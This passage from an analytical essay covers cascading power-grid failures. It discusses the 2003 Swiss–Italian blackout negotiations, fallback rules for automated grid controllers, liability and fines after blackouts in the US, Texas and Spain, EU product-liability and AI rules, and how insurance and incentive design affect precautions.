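People have also negotiated while a cascade was developing. At 03:01 on 28 September 2003, a line in Switzerland that carried power towards Italy touched a tree and disconnected. Its load moved to a second Swiss line, which could carry the extra current for about 15 minutes. According to UCTE's *Final Report of the Investigation Committee on the 28 September 2003 Blackout* (2004), by the association of European grid operators at the time, events then went as follows:

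| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 03:08 | Swiss staff try to switch the first line back on and fail |
| 03:11 | The Swiss coordination centre phones Rome and asks Italy to import 300 MW less |
| 03:21 | Italy completes the reduction |
| 03:25 | The second line, sagging from the heat, also touches a tree and disconnects |
| 12 seconds later | The other lines to Italy have disconnected |
| About 2.5 minutes after that | The Italian grid collapses |

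Italy agreed to cut its imports by 300 MW and did so, but this only brought it back to its schedule, and the line needed a much larger cut. Italy was using about 3,500 MW to pump water uphill for storage, and switching off those pumps would have been the right response. The Swiss staff did not ask for this, and did not know that the line could stay overloaded for only about 15 minutes.

Each side could blame the other afterwards. SFOE, the Swiss energy office, said the Swiss centre had asked for help immediately and Italy had responded too slowly. But UCTE recorded a ten-minute delay before the call and criticised the Swiss staff for lacking urgency and making an inadequate request.

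A single round of PJM and MISO's exchange takes longer than Spain's whole collapse did, though software could exchange messages faster. Poudel and colleagues report how many rounds their agents took but not how long those rounds lasted, and an agent could test up to five possible concessions before each reply. Only Hines and Talukdar's agents were designed to finish within a second.

### What applies when talks fail

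Each of these systems has a default. If the operator responsible for a congested line between PJM and MISO can't bring the line within its limit, it uses a preset price, which MISO and PJM (2022) put at 2,000 dollars for MISO's lines and 1,000 for PJM's. It can use the neighbour's price instead if the neighbour can solve the problem for less. In the Pacific Northwest experiment, the formula's last compromise took effect after the tenth round. Hines and Talukdar's agents stopped negotiating after 0.8 seconds, and each then carried out its own latest plan.

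The default outcome affects the bargaining even when the talks succeed, because an agent has no reason to accept anything worse than what it would get if they failed. If the last compromise applies automatically after a failure, an agent that likes it can wait. The cost agent was told in its instructions that it would "not be considered in the future" if the talks failed, but the actual rule imposed no such penalty.

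A compromise can also be unsafe. In the experiment, any mixture of two workable sets of setpoints was itself workable. But on a real grid, one controller may need a switch open while another needs it closed, and a switch has no halfway position.

A better default is an action that engineers have already tested and that does not depend on anything the agents said during the talks. An arbiter or a priority rule can supply it. The deadline for starting it should depend on how long the equipment can last and how long the action takes. In the Italian case, the second line could last until about 03:16 and the reduction took ten minutes, so the request had to go out by about 03:06, five minutes before anyone phoned. Switching off the pumps was normal practice in an emergency, but the two operators had no formal agreement to do it. With such an agreement, Italy could have stopped the pumps first,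 and the two sides could then have bargained over a cheaper way to keep the line within its limit.

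## Who pays when a failure spreads between companies?

Customers usually bear most of the cost when a failure spreads. Utilities' terms of service exclude most claims, fines are small compared with the damage, and claimants struggle to prove which company caused a blackout when dozens of companies' equipment was involved. PJM and MISO have agreed who pays for relief on a congested line, but their formula does not cover the homes and factories that would lose power if the relief came too late.

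### Gross negligence in the United States

A US utility serves its customers under a tariff, a set of prices and terms that a regulator has approved. Tariffs commonly exclude claims for power cuts unless the utility was grossly negligent, meaning its carelessness went far beyond an ordinary mistake. Regulators accept this because a utility has to serve everyone at regulated prices and would have to recover the cost of unlimited claims from those same customers.

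The New York City blackout of July 1977 led to two rulings about Consolidated Edison. In 1981 the state's highest court upheld a jury's verdict that the utility had been grossly negligent and owed a grocery chain compensation. Four years later the same court rejected a claim by Julius Strauss, a 77-year-old tenant who had fallen on unlit stairs on the way to fetch water. Strauss had a contract with the utility for electricity in his apartment, but the contract for lighting the stairs was with his landlord. The court did not want to expose the utility to claims from everyone affected by the blackout.

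That reasoning matters in a cascade because most victims have no contract with the company whose equipment spread the failure. A factory in Michigan that lost power in August 2003, for example, would normally not have been a FirstEnergy customer.

### Fines for breaking reliability standards

NERC's standards were voluntary in 2003, so nobody could fine FirstEnergy for breaking them. They became mandatory in 2007, and the maximum penalty is now more than $1.5 million per violation per day. Two later blackouts led to the following settlements:

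| Blackout | Company or body | Settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Florida, 26 February 2008 | Florida Power & Light | $25 million |
| | Florida's regional reliability body | $350,000 |
| Southwest, 8 September 2011 | WECC, then the western reliability coordinator | $16 million |
| | Imperial Irrigation District, a local utility | $12 million |
| | California's grid operator | $6 million |
| | Arizona Public Service | $3.25 million |
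| | Southern California Edison | $650,000 |

In Florida, an engineer investigating a faulty switch near Miami had turned off both its main and backup relays. When the switch short-circuited, the nearest protection could not clear the fault, and customers using about 3,650 MW lost power. In the Southwest, a technician in Arizona skipped a step while switching equipment, which disconnected a 500 kV line. Within 11 minutes, 2.7 million customers in Arizona, southern California and Mexico had lost power.

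The 2011 settlements show that a regulator can penalise several companies for one cascade without deciding which caused it. FERC and NERC looked at whether each company had broken a standard. The largest settlement was with the reliability coordinator, although it owned none of the lines.

But the five settlements add up to $37.9 million, or about $14 for each customer who lost power, and none of it went to those customers. An early estimate from the National University System in California put losses in the San Diego area alone at around $100 million. Much of the settlement money also stayed in the industry. Imperial Irrigation District, for example, paid $3 million of its $12 million settlement and had to spend the other $9 million on improving reliability.

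### Three rulings after the Texas freeze

Thousands of people sued over the February 2021 power cuts in Texas, in which shortages of gas and electricity made each other worse. The possible defendants were the system operator, power plant owners and local grid companies.

The Texas Supreme Court ruled in June 2023, by five votes to four, that ERCOT has sovereign immunity, the protection from lawsuits that a state normally has. The cases concerned payments and market forecasts, but the immunity also covers claims over the power cuts. The dissenting judges thought that ERCOT should answer in court like the private non-profit company it is, but the majority stressed that it carries out a public function under the full control of the state's utility commission. Households therefore cannot collect damages from ERCOT, though politicians can still discipline it, and Texas replaced its board in 2021.

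In December 2023 an appeals court in Houston ordered the dismissal of claims against power plant owners. Texas had separated power plants, networks and retail suppliers when it opened its market to competition. The plant owners sell electricity wholesale and have no direct relationship with households, so the court found that they owed households no duty to keep generating.

The grid companies were the ones that cut off people's power, and their tariff protects them from claims of ordinary negligence. In June 2025 the Texas Supreme Court decided that the claimants had not alleged conduct amounting to gross negligence or intentional nuisance, but it let them rewrite the gross negligence claim. Under Texas law, gross negligence requires that the defendant knew of an extreme risk and carried on regardless, which is hard to prove against a company that was obeying an emergency order to save the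 grid.

Each ruling has a sensible reason, but together they leave a household with almost nobody to sue. The requirement of actual knowledge would cause further trouble if software chose which circuits to disconnect. A court would have to ask what the owner's staff knew about how the software was likely to behave, and a company that had never tested it could say it knew very little.

### Spain's regulator opens more than a hundred cases

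In Spain the companies still disagree about who is to blame for the blackout of April 2025. Red Eléctrica, the system operator, insists in its first-anniversary press release, *28 de abril, un año después* (2026), that it "did not fail". It points to at least nine plants that disconnected wrongly while voltage on the main grid was still within limits. It also cites simulations by ENTSO-E panel members from outside the company, in which the grid survived if several conventional plants absorbed more reactive power.

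The power companies blame the grid operator, Red Eléctrica, for the blackout. Marina Serrano, who chairs their association, Aelec, argues that Red Eléctrica ran the grid that day with the year's lowest level of conventional generation and ignored repeated warnings about voltage, according to Bolsamania's *Las grandes eléctricas insisten en culpar a REE del apagón* (2026).

Both accounts could be right. The grid might have survived if the plants had absorbed more reactive power, or if Red Eléctrica had scheduled more plants. ENTSO-E's report does not favor either account. According to a transcript from the Congreso de los Diputados, the lower house of Spain's parliament, the energy regulator testified that the panel neither assigned responsibility nor interpreted the rules. Red Eléctrica therefore draws a conclusion from the report that the panel did not set out to reach.

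That regulator, the CNMC, opened its first cases on 17 April 2026. One was against Red Eléctrica and 19 concerned power plants, including some belonging to Endesa, Naturgy, Iberdrola and Repsol, according to Ara's *Competition points to Red Eléctrica for its role during the blackout* (2026). By June there were more than 100 cases. In a statement a week after the first cases, the CNMC (2026) said it had found signs of breaches lasting long periods, some on days other than 28 April. It also said that opening a case against a company did not mean the company had caused the blackout, which had many causes. Each case can take 9 to 18 months, depending on how serious the alleged breach is.

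Economía Digital's *El relevo de Cani Fernández en la CNMC deja en el aire* (2026) put the possible fines at 558 million euros in June, presumably by adding up legal maximums. Spanish law allows fines of up to 60 million euros for a very serious breach and 6 million for a serious one. The maximum for a minor breach is 600,000 euros, according to Qué!'s *La CNMC prepara las primeras multas por el apagón* (2026). El Español's *La CNMC ya tiene cuantificadas las primeras sanciones por el apagón* (2026) reported on 3 December that only three cases were classed as very serious, against Iberdrola, a company called ANAT and Red Eléctrica's parent, Redeia. By then the CNMC had calculated its first fines, all for minor breaches, and some serious cases could be reduced to minor.

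About fifty cases should close in March 2027, with the most important, Red Eléctrica's, left until the end, according to Qué!'s *Las multas de la CNMC por el gran apagón eléctrico* (2026).

The CNMC has already cut the incentive part of Red Eléctrica's pay as system operator by 84% for the year of the blackout (Leal, 2026, *La CNMC recorta un 84% los incentivos a Red Eléctrica*). The regulator has also criticised Red Eléctrica's coordination of the power stations that restart the grid, and warned that nobody has ever fully tested the restart process (González, 2026, *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures*). Performance pay lets a regulator respond to poor results within a year or two, without first proving who caused a blackout, but the regulator can take away only as much as the incentive was worth.

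### Repsol's 120 million euros

Fines do not compensate anyone, so customers and their insurers have gone to court. The largest known claim comes from the oil company Repsol. Its refineries had to switch to emergency mode when the grid collapsed, which damaged equipment and cut production. Repsol sued for 120 million euros in October 2026 after settlement talks failed, according to Irigoyen (2026) in *Spanish energy company Repsol sues Iberdrola, Naturgy and Endesa for 120 million*. By comparison, the CNMC set the cost of restoring supply at 38.7 million euros, as García-Juez (2026) reports in *La CNMC más avara fija en 38,7 millones los costes de reposición*.

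Irigoyen writes that Repsol sued the companies contracted to supply its refineries: Naturgy in Galicia, Iberdrola near Bilbao, and Endesa in Tarragona and Puertollano. It also named Red Eléctrica as jointly liable. Euronews' *Repsol sues Spanish power firms for €120m over 2025 blackout* (2026) instead describes the defendants as those groups' distribution companies, which run the local networks. The difference could matter in court, because a supplier sells electricity under a contract while a distributor is responsible for delivering it. Either way, a customer that sues the company serving its own connection doesn't have to identify the one solar plant or relay that started the cascade. The defendant can then try to recover the money from whoever it thinks was at fault.

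This approach has worked before. Irigoyen notes that a court ordered Iberdrola to pay 17.88 million euros in a case over Petronor, Repsol's subsidiary near Bilbao. But *Repsol emprende una arriesgada maniobra y exige 120 millones por el apagón* (García-Juez, 2026) reports that lawyers consider the new case very different and much more complex. Repsol also owns at least one of the plants in the CNMC's first cases, so the defendants may argue that Repsol shares the blame.

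Many insurers made their own claims before the first anniversary to avoid losing the right to sue. People in the industry expect the litigation to take more than two years.

### What the new EU rules cover

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. It requires a manufacturer to pay for harm from a defective product even if the victim cannot show that the manufacturer was careless. The directive covers software, including AI, whether it runs on a device or remotely.

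Several provisions suit conflicts between controllers unusually well. A court deciding whether a product is defective must consider the foreseeable effects of connected products and of the product's ability to keep learning after it is sold. Manufacturers remain liable for defects caused by updates they control. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if a company refuses. If the technology's complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the victim may only have to show that the product was likely defective or that the defect likely caused the damage. When several manufacturers are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim the whole amount from any of them.

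But only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury, lost data or damage to property that they do not use solely for work, so a refinery owner cannot use it. A manufacturer is also not liable if the defect resulted from obeying a legal requirement. Manufacturers of the German inverters that had to switch off at 50.2 Hz would probably have had that defence, and so might manufacturers of Spanish solar plants whose rules required a fixed power factor.

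Electricity counts as a product too. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, under the older directive, that a local grid company that changes electricity's voltage for its customers is a producer. The case concerned a surge that had damaged equipment belonging to Cafpi, a French credit broker. A household whose appliances were burned out by high voltage could rely on the same reasoning. It is less clear whether electricity counts as defective when it is never delivered.

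A separate AI liability directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have helped more with claims between companies. Where claimants had to prove fault, it would have let courts presume in some cases that a breach of duty had caused an AI system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Companies therefore have to rely on contracts and the national laws of the EU's 27 member states.

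The AI Act sets out how providers and users must manage AI, but does not compensate victims. It treats AI as high-risk when it is a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. As Sharma and Pursiainen point out, the Act does not ban fully automated operation, but it requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them. One way to do this is to build in limits that the system cannot override. The EU has postponed these obligations from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. They will apply to systems already in use by then only if the design changes significantly afterwards.

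The category is also narrower than it sounds. The Act's introduction describes safety components as systems that protect infrastructure or people but are not needed for the infrastructure to work, such as water pressure monitors. A battery's trading software is there to earn money, so the battery's owner could argue that the software is not a safety component, even if its orders can overload a line.

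### Everyone followed the rules

In most legal systems, a claimant who alleges negligence has to show that the defendant breached a duty and that the breach caused the loss. Both are hard to prove in a cascading failure when every device met its specification.

If a relay tripped at a voltage the specification allowed its owner to choose, the owner can argue that there was no breach. The claimant must then argue that the specification was carelessly written. A regulator or standards committee often wrote it, and may have immunity or no money. Following a standard does not always protect a company in court, but it is strong evidence of reasonable care.

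Causation is even harder to establish. Suppose a grid can survive the sudden loss of 600 MW, and ten solar plants of 100 MW each disconnect together. If any one of them had stayed connected, the grid would still have lost 900 MW and collapsed, so each owner can say that its plant made no difference. If only seven plants had disconnected, with their owners acting in exactly the same way, keeping any one of them connected would have saved the grid, so each owner would have caused the entire blackout.

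Courts can address this by asking whether a company contributed substantially to the harm. They then have to decide how large each contribution was. Simply dividing the blame by megawatts could be unfair, because the first plant to disconnect may have raised the voltage that tripped the other nine. A fair division requires simulating what would have happened without each plant. The models needed for this are often secret, and each side can hire its own experts.

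The records may also be missing. pv magazine reports that Spain's local grid companies had no access to actual production data for generators below 1 MW, mainly rooftop solar. Two inverter makers voluntarily gave investigators combined data, but they would have less reason to help a claimant who might sue them.

There are more possible defendants when a controller learns. A battery might overload a line because the developer chose a poor training method, because the owner rewarded only revenue, or because a supplier's forecasts were wrong. Sharma and Pursiainen warn that delegating decisions to such systems makes it less clear how responsibility is divided among designers, operators and infrastructure owners. To prove that better training would have prevented the harm, a claimant might have to train another version and test it on a reconstruction of the event.

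The CNMC has avoided much of this problem by investigating breaches whether or not they contributed to the blackout. A breach alone is enough for a fine, but a customer who wants compensation still has to connect the breach to the loss.

### Two firms and one precaution each

Liability also affects how careful companies are before anything goes wrong. Suppose two firms' controllers share a grid and have a 10% chance of jointly causing a failure with a harm of 100. Each firm can take a precaution that costs 3, such as testing its controller against the other's. The chance of failure falls to 5% if one firm does so and to 1% if both do.

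| | Neither takes care | One takes care | Both take care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of precautions | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Average harm | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| Total | 10 | 8 | 7 |

Both firms should therefore take care. But suppose the law makes them split any loss equally. If the other firm is careless, a firm that takes care pays 3 for care plus half of the 5 loss, or 5.5, while a careless one pays half of 10, or 5. If the other firm is careful, a firm that takes care pays 3 plus half of 1, or 3.5, while a careless one pays half of 5, or 2.5. Carelessness is cheaper either way, so neither firm takes care, and each pays 5 when it would have paid 3.5 if both had taken care.

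When two firms share a loss equally, each pays the full price of its own precautions but gets only half the benefit. The problem gets worse with more firms. If 50 firms shared the loss equally, a precaution costing 3 would have to reduce the average harm by more than 150 before any of them would buy it.

The next table compares that rule with two others, showing one firm's average cost if it is careless and if it takes care.

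| Rule | If the other firm is careless | If the other firm takes care |
|---|---|---|
| The firms split the loss equally | 5 or 5.5 | 2.5 or 3.5 |
| Each firm pays the whole loss | 10 or 8 | 5 or 4 |
| A firm that breaks a clear standard pays everything | 5 or 3 | 5 or 3.5 |

The last rule is assumed to split the loss between the firms if both or neither broke the standard. Under either of the last two rules, taking care is cheaper for each firm whatever the other does.

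If each firm must pay the whole loss, a court does not need to know what the right precaution was. But the two firms would together pay 200 for a harm of 100. If victims received it all, they would profit from the failure, so half would have to go to the state. With 50 firms, the total would be 5,000, which is unworkable for a large blackout.

The clear standard needs only one payment of 100, but someone has to write it and set it at the right level, and breaches must be provable. Suppose the other firm is careful, and a careless firm pays only an equal share if nobody can prove its breach. Carelessness then costs 2.5 if the breach isn't proved and 5 if it is, while taking care costs 3.5. Care is cheaper only if the chance of proof is above 40%. That chance may well have been lower for a Spanish plant with no fault recorder.

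### When the loss is bigger than the company

All of these calculations assume that the firms can pay, but a small company that trades batteries with rented software might own very little. Under the rule that each firm pays the whole loss, suppose the other firm is careful and the small company has assets of only 20. Carelessness costs the small company 5% of 20, or 1, while care costs it more than 3. The precaution would be worth buying only if the company had assets of more than 75.

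Joint liability protects victims by letting them collect the full amount from any responsible company. If one firm is poor and the other is rich, the rich firm pays the remaining 80. This gives the rich firm a reason to take care even if the poor firm does not. Taking care costs it 3 and leaves a 5% chance of paying 80, for an expected cost of 7, compared with 8 if it does nothing. It would also gain by paying for the poor firm's precaution, which would cost 3 and reduce its expected liability by 3.2. But on a real grid, the rich firm may not know which of its neighbours has a risky controller, and it cannot choose who connects next to it. And if both companies are solvent and the law later lets them split the bill equally, the incentives are the same as under equal division, where neither takes care.

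A very large liability can bankrupt a company and leave victims without full compensation. California courts make utilities pay for fires their power lines start, even if the utility was not careless. In January 2019, PG&E filed for bankruptcy, expecting wildfire claims of more than $30 billion. A trust for fire victims received $13.5 billion, half of it in PG&E shares, and has paid people only about 70% of what it agreed they had lost.

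Strict liability of this kind avoids arguments about fault, which is useful when outsiders cannot inspect a controller. But in a cascade, the rule must specify which company is strictly liable. If it is always the company whose equipment failed first, only that company has a reason to take care. In the two-firm example, the total would then be 8. The operators of the sites that disconnected in Virginia, or of the plants in Spain that disconnected a few seconds after their neighbours, would owe nothing.

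### Liability can make equipment leave the grid

PG&E also responded by cutting power to more than two million people during dry, windy weather in October 2019, so that its lines could not start fires. Some of those cuts probably prevented fires. But the company was liable for fires and faced little risk from claims over lost power. In 2023 the state's supreme court rejected a customer's lawsuit over the cuts, because damages would have interfered with the regulator's supervision of such shutoffs.

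A controller's owner could face the same imbalance. Suppose a battery that stays connected during a disturbance has a 2% chance of worsening it and causing harm of 100. Disconnecting costs the owner 0.5 in lost revenue but adds 4 percentage points to the chance of a cascade with the same harm. If the owner is liable only for what the battery does while connected, staying connected costs it 2 on average and disconnecting costs 0.5, so software that minimises the owner's costs would learn to disconnect. But disconnecting costs everyone together 4.5 on average, compared with 2 for staying connected.

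Liability should therefore depend on the ride-through rules. Owners should be protected from claims about the consequences if their equipment stays connected as required, but not if it disconnects early. This protection should not cover a controller that operates erratically while connected, for example by amplifying a voltage swing.

Fines can enforce such a rule before anyone suffers a loss, but they work only if the expected fine exceeds the savings from breaking the rule. Suppose a Spanish plant saves 200,000 euros a year by absorbing too little reactive power, and the regulator has a one in four chance of catching it each year. The fine for a minor breach is capped at 600,000 euros, so the plant would expect to pay at most 150,000 euros a year and would still profit from the breach.

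### Insurance and shared funds

Governments could make owners of large controllers buy insurance, as they do for car drivers. The insurer could then pay even if the battery company were insolvent. Insurance could also encourage care. If each firm must insure against the whole loss and the other firm is careful, a fair premium is 5 for a careless firm and 1 for a careful one. Spending 3 on the precaution would therefore save a firm 4 in premiums.

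That works only if the insurer can tell the two firms apart. If it charges both the same, neither has a financial reason to take care. Insurance may already be softening the effect of the Spanish claims. Naturgy passed the claims it received to its insurers and set no money aside for them in its accounts, although the CNMC had opened 11 cases against it, according to Economía Digital's *Naturgy se escuda en sus aseguradoras y no hace provisiones* (2026). The insurers may raise its premiums later, but their policies were in place long before anyone had examined how its plants' settings would interact with other companies' settings.

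Cascades are also difficult to insure because the losses arrive together. An insurer that covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance per year of claiming a million euros, expects to pay 10 million a year. If the claims are independent, it will almost never pay more than 25 million in a year. If they all come from the same blackout, the insurer pays nothing for decades and then a billion in a day. Insurers usually respond to such risks with low limits and exclusions, so if a law required full cover, companies might find no one willing to sell it.

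A shared fund can spread the loss over a whole industry. Congress created one for the US nuclear industry in 1975. The owner of each reactor buys about $500 million of insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all US reactors must contribute, up to about $166 million per reactor. Together, the insurance and contributions provide around $16 billion. Because an accident at one plant would cost all the owners money, they have good reason to watch each other. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, they set up a joint institute that inspects plants, and its ratings affect some insurance premiums.

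Copying this for grid controllers would be harder. The United States has fewer than a hundred working reactors, run by a few experienced companies, while a grid can have thousands of batteries and millions of small solar systems. Inspectors could cover only the largest installations. If every owner paid the same fee per megawatt, the fund would compensate victims but, like an equal split, would not reward safer settings. Fees could instead depend on things an engineer can check, such as a passed ride-through test or a working fault recorder.

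Customers may pay into the fund as well. California created a $21 billion wildfire fund after PG&E's bankruptcy, with half coming from utilities' shareholders and half from electricity bills. In 2025 the state arranged another $18 billion because claims from a single fire near Los Angeles could exhaust the fund.

### A reason to lose the recording

Heavier liability also makes incident data riskier for the company that holds it. Suppose a company has broken a standard and will have to pay 100 if a court finds out. A fault recording raises the chance of that from 40% to 80%, which adds 40 to what the company can expect to pay. The company therefore has a reason not to install the recorder, to keep the data only briefly, or to tell investigators as little as the law allows, even though engineers need the recording to prevent the next cascade.

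Aviation deals with this by separating the investigation of an accident from the lawsuit. In the United States, claimants cannot use the accident board's conclusions as evidence in a claim for damages, but they can use its factual reports. Airlines and manufacturers can therefore discuss what went wrong without the board's analysis being used against them in court. The same rule could protect grid investigators' analysis. ENTSO-E's panel also wants standard rules on data collection, so that owners can no longer choose what to keep.

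If the law presumed a breach whenever a recording was missing, companies would have a reason to keep the data. The company in the example would expect to pay 100 without the recording and 80 with it. An owner that had followed the standard would have even more reason, because the recording would clear it. The presumption would be unfair to a household with a rooftop inverter, so it should apply only to owners that the connection rules require to keep records.

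For a learning controller, those records should include the version that was running at the time, so an owner who has overwritten that version should face the same presumption.
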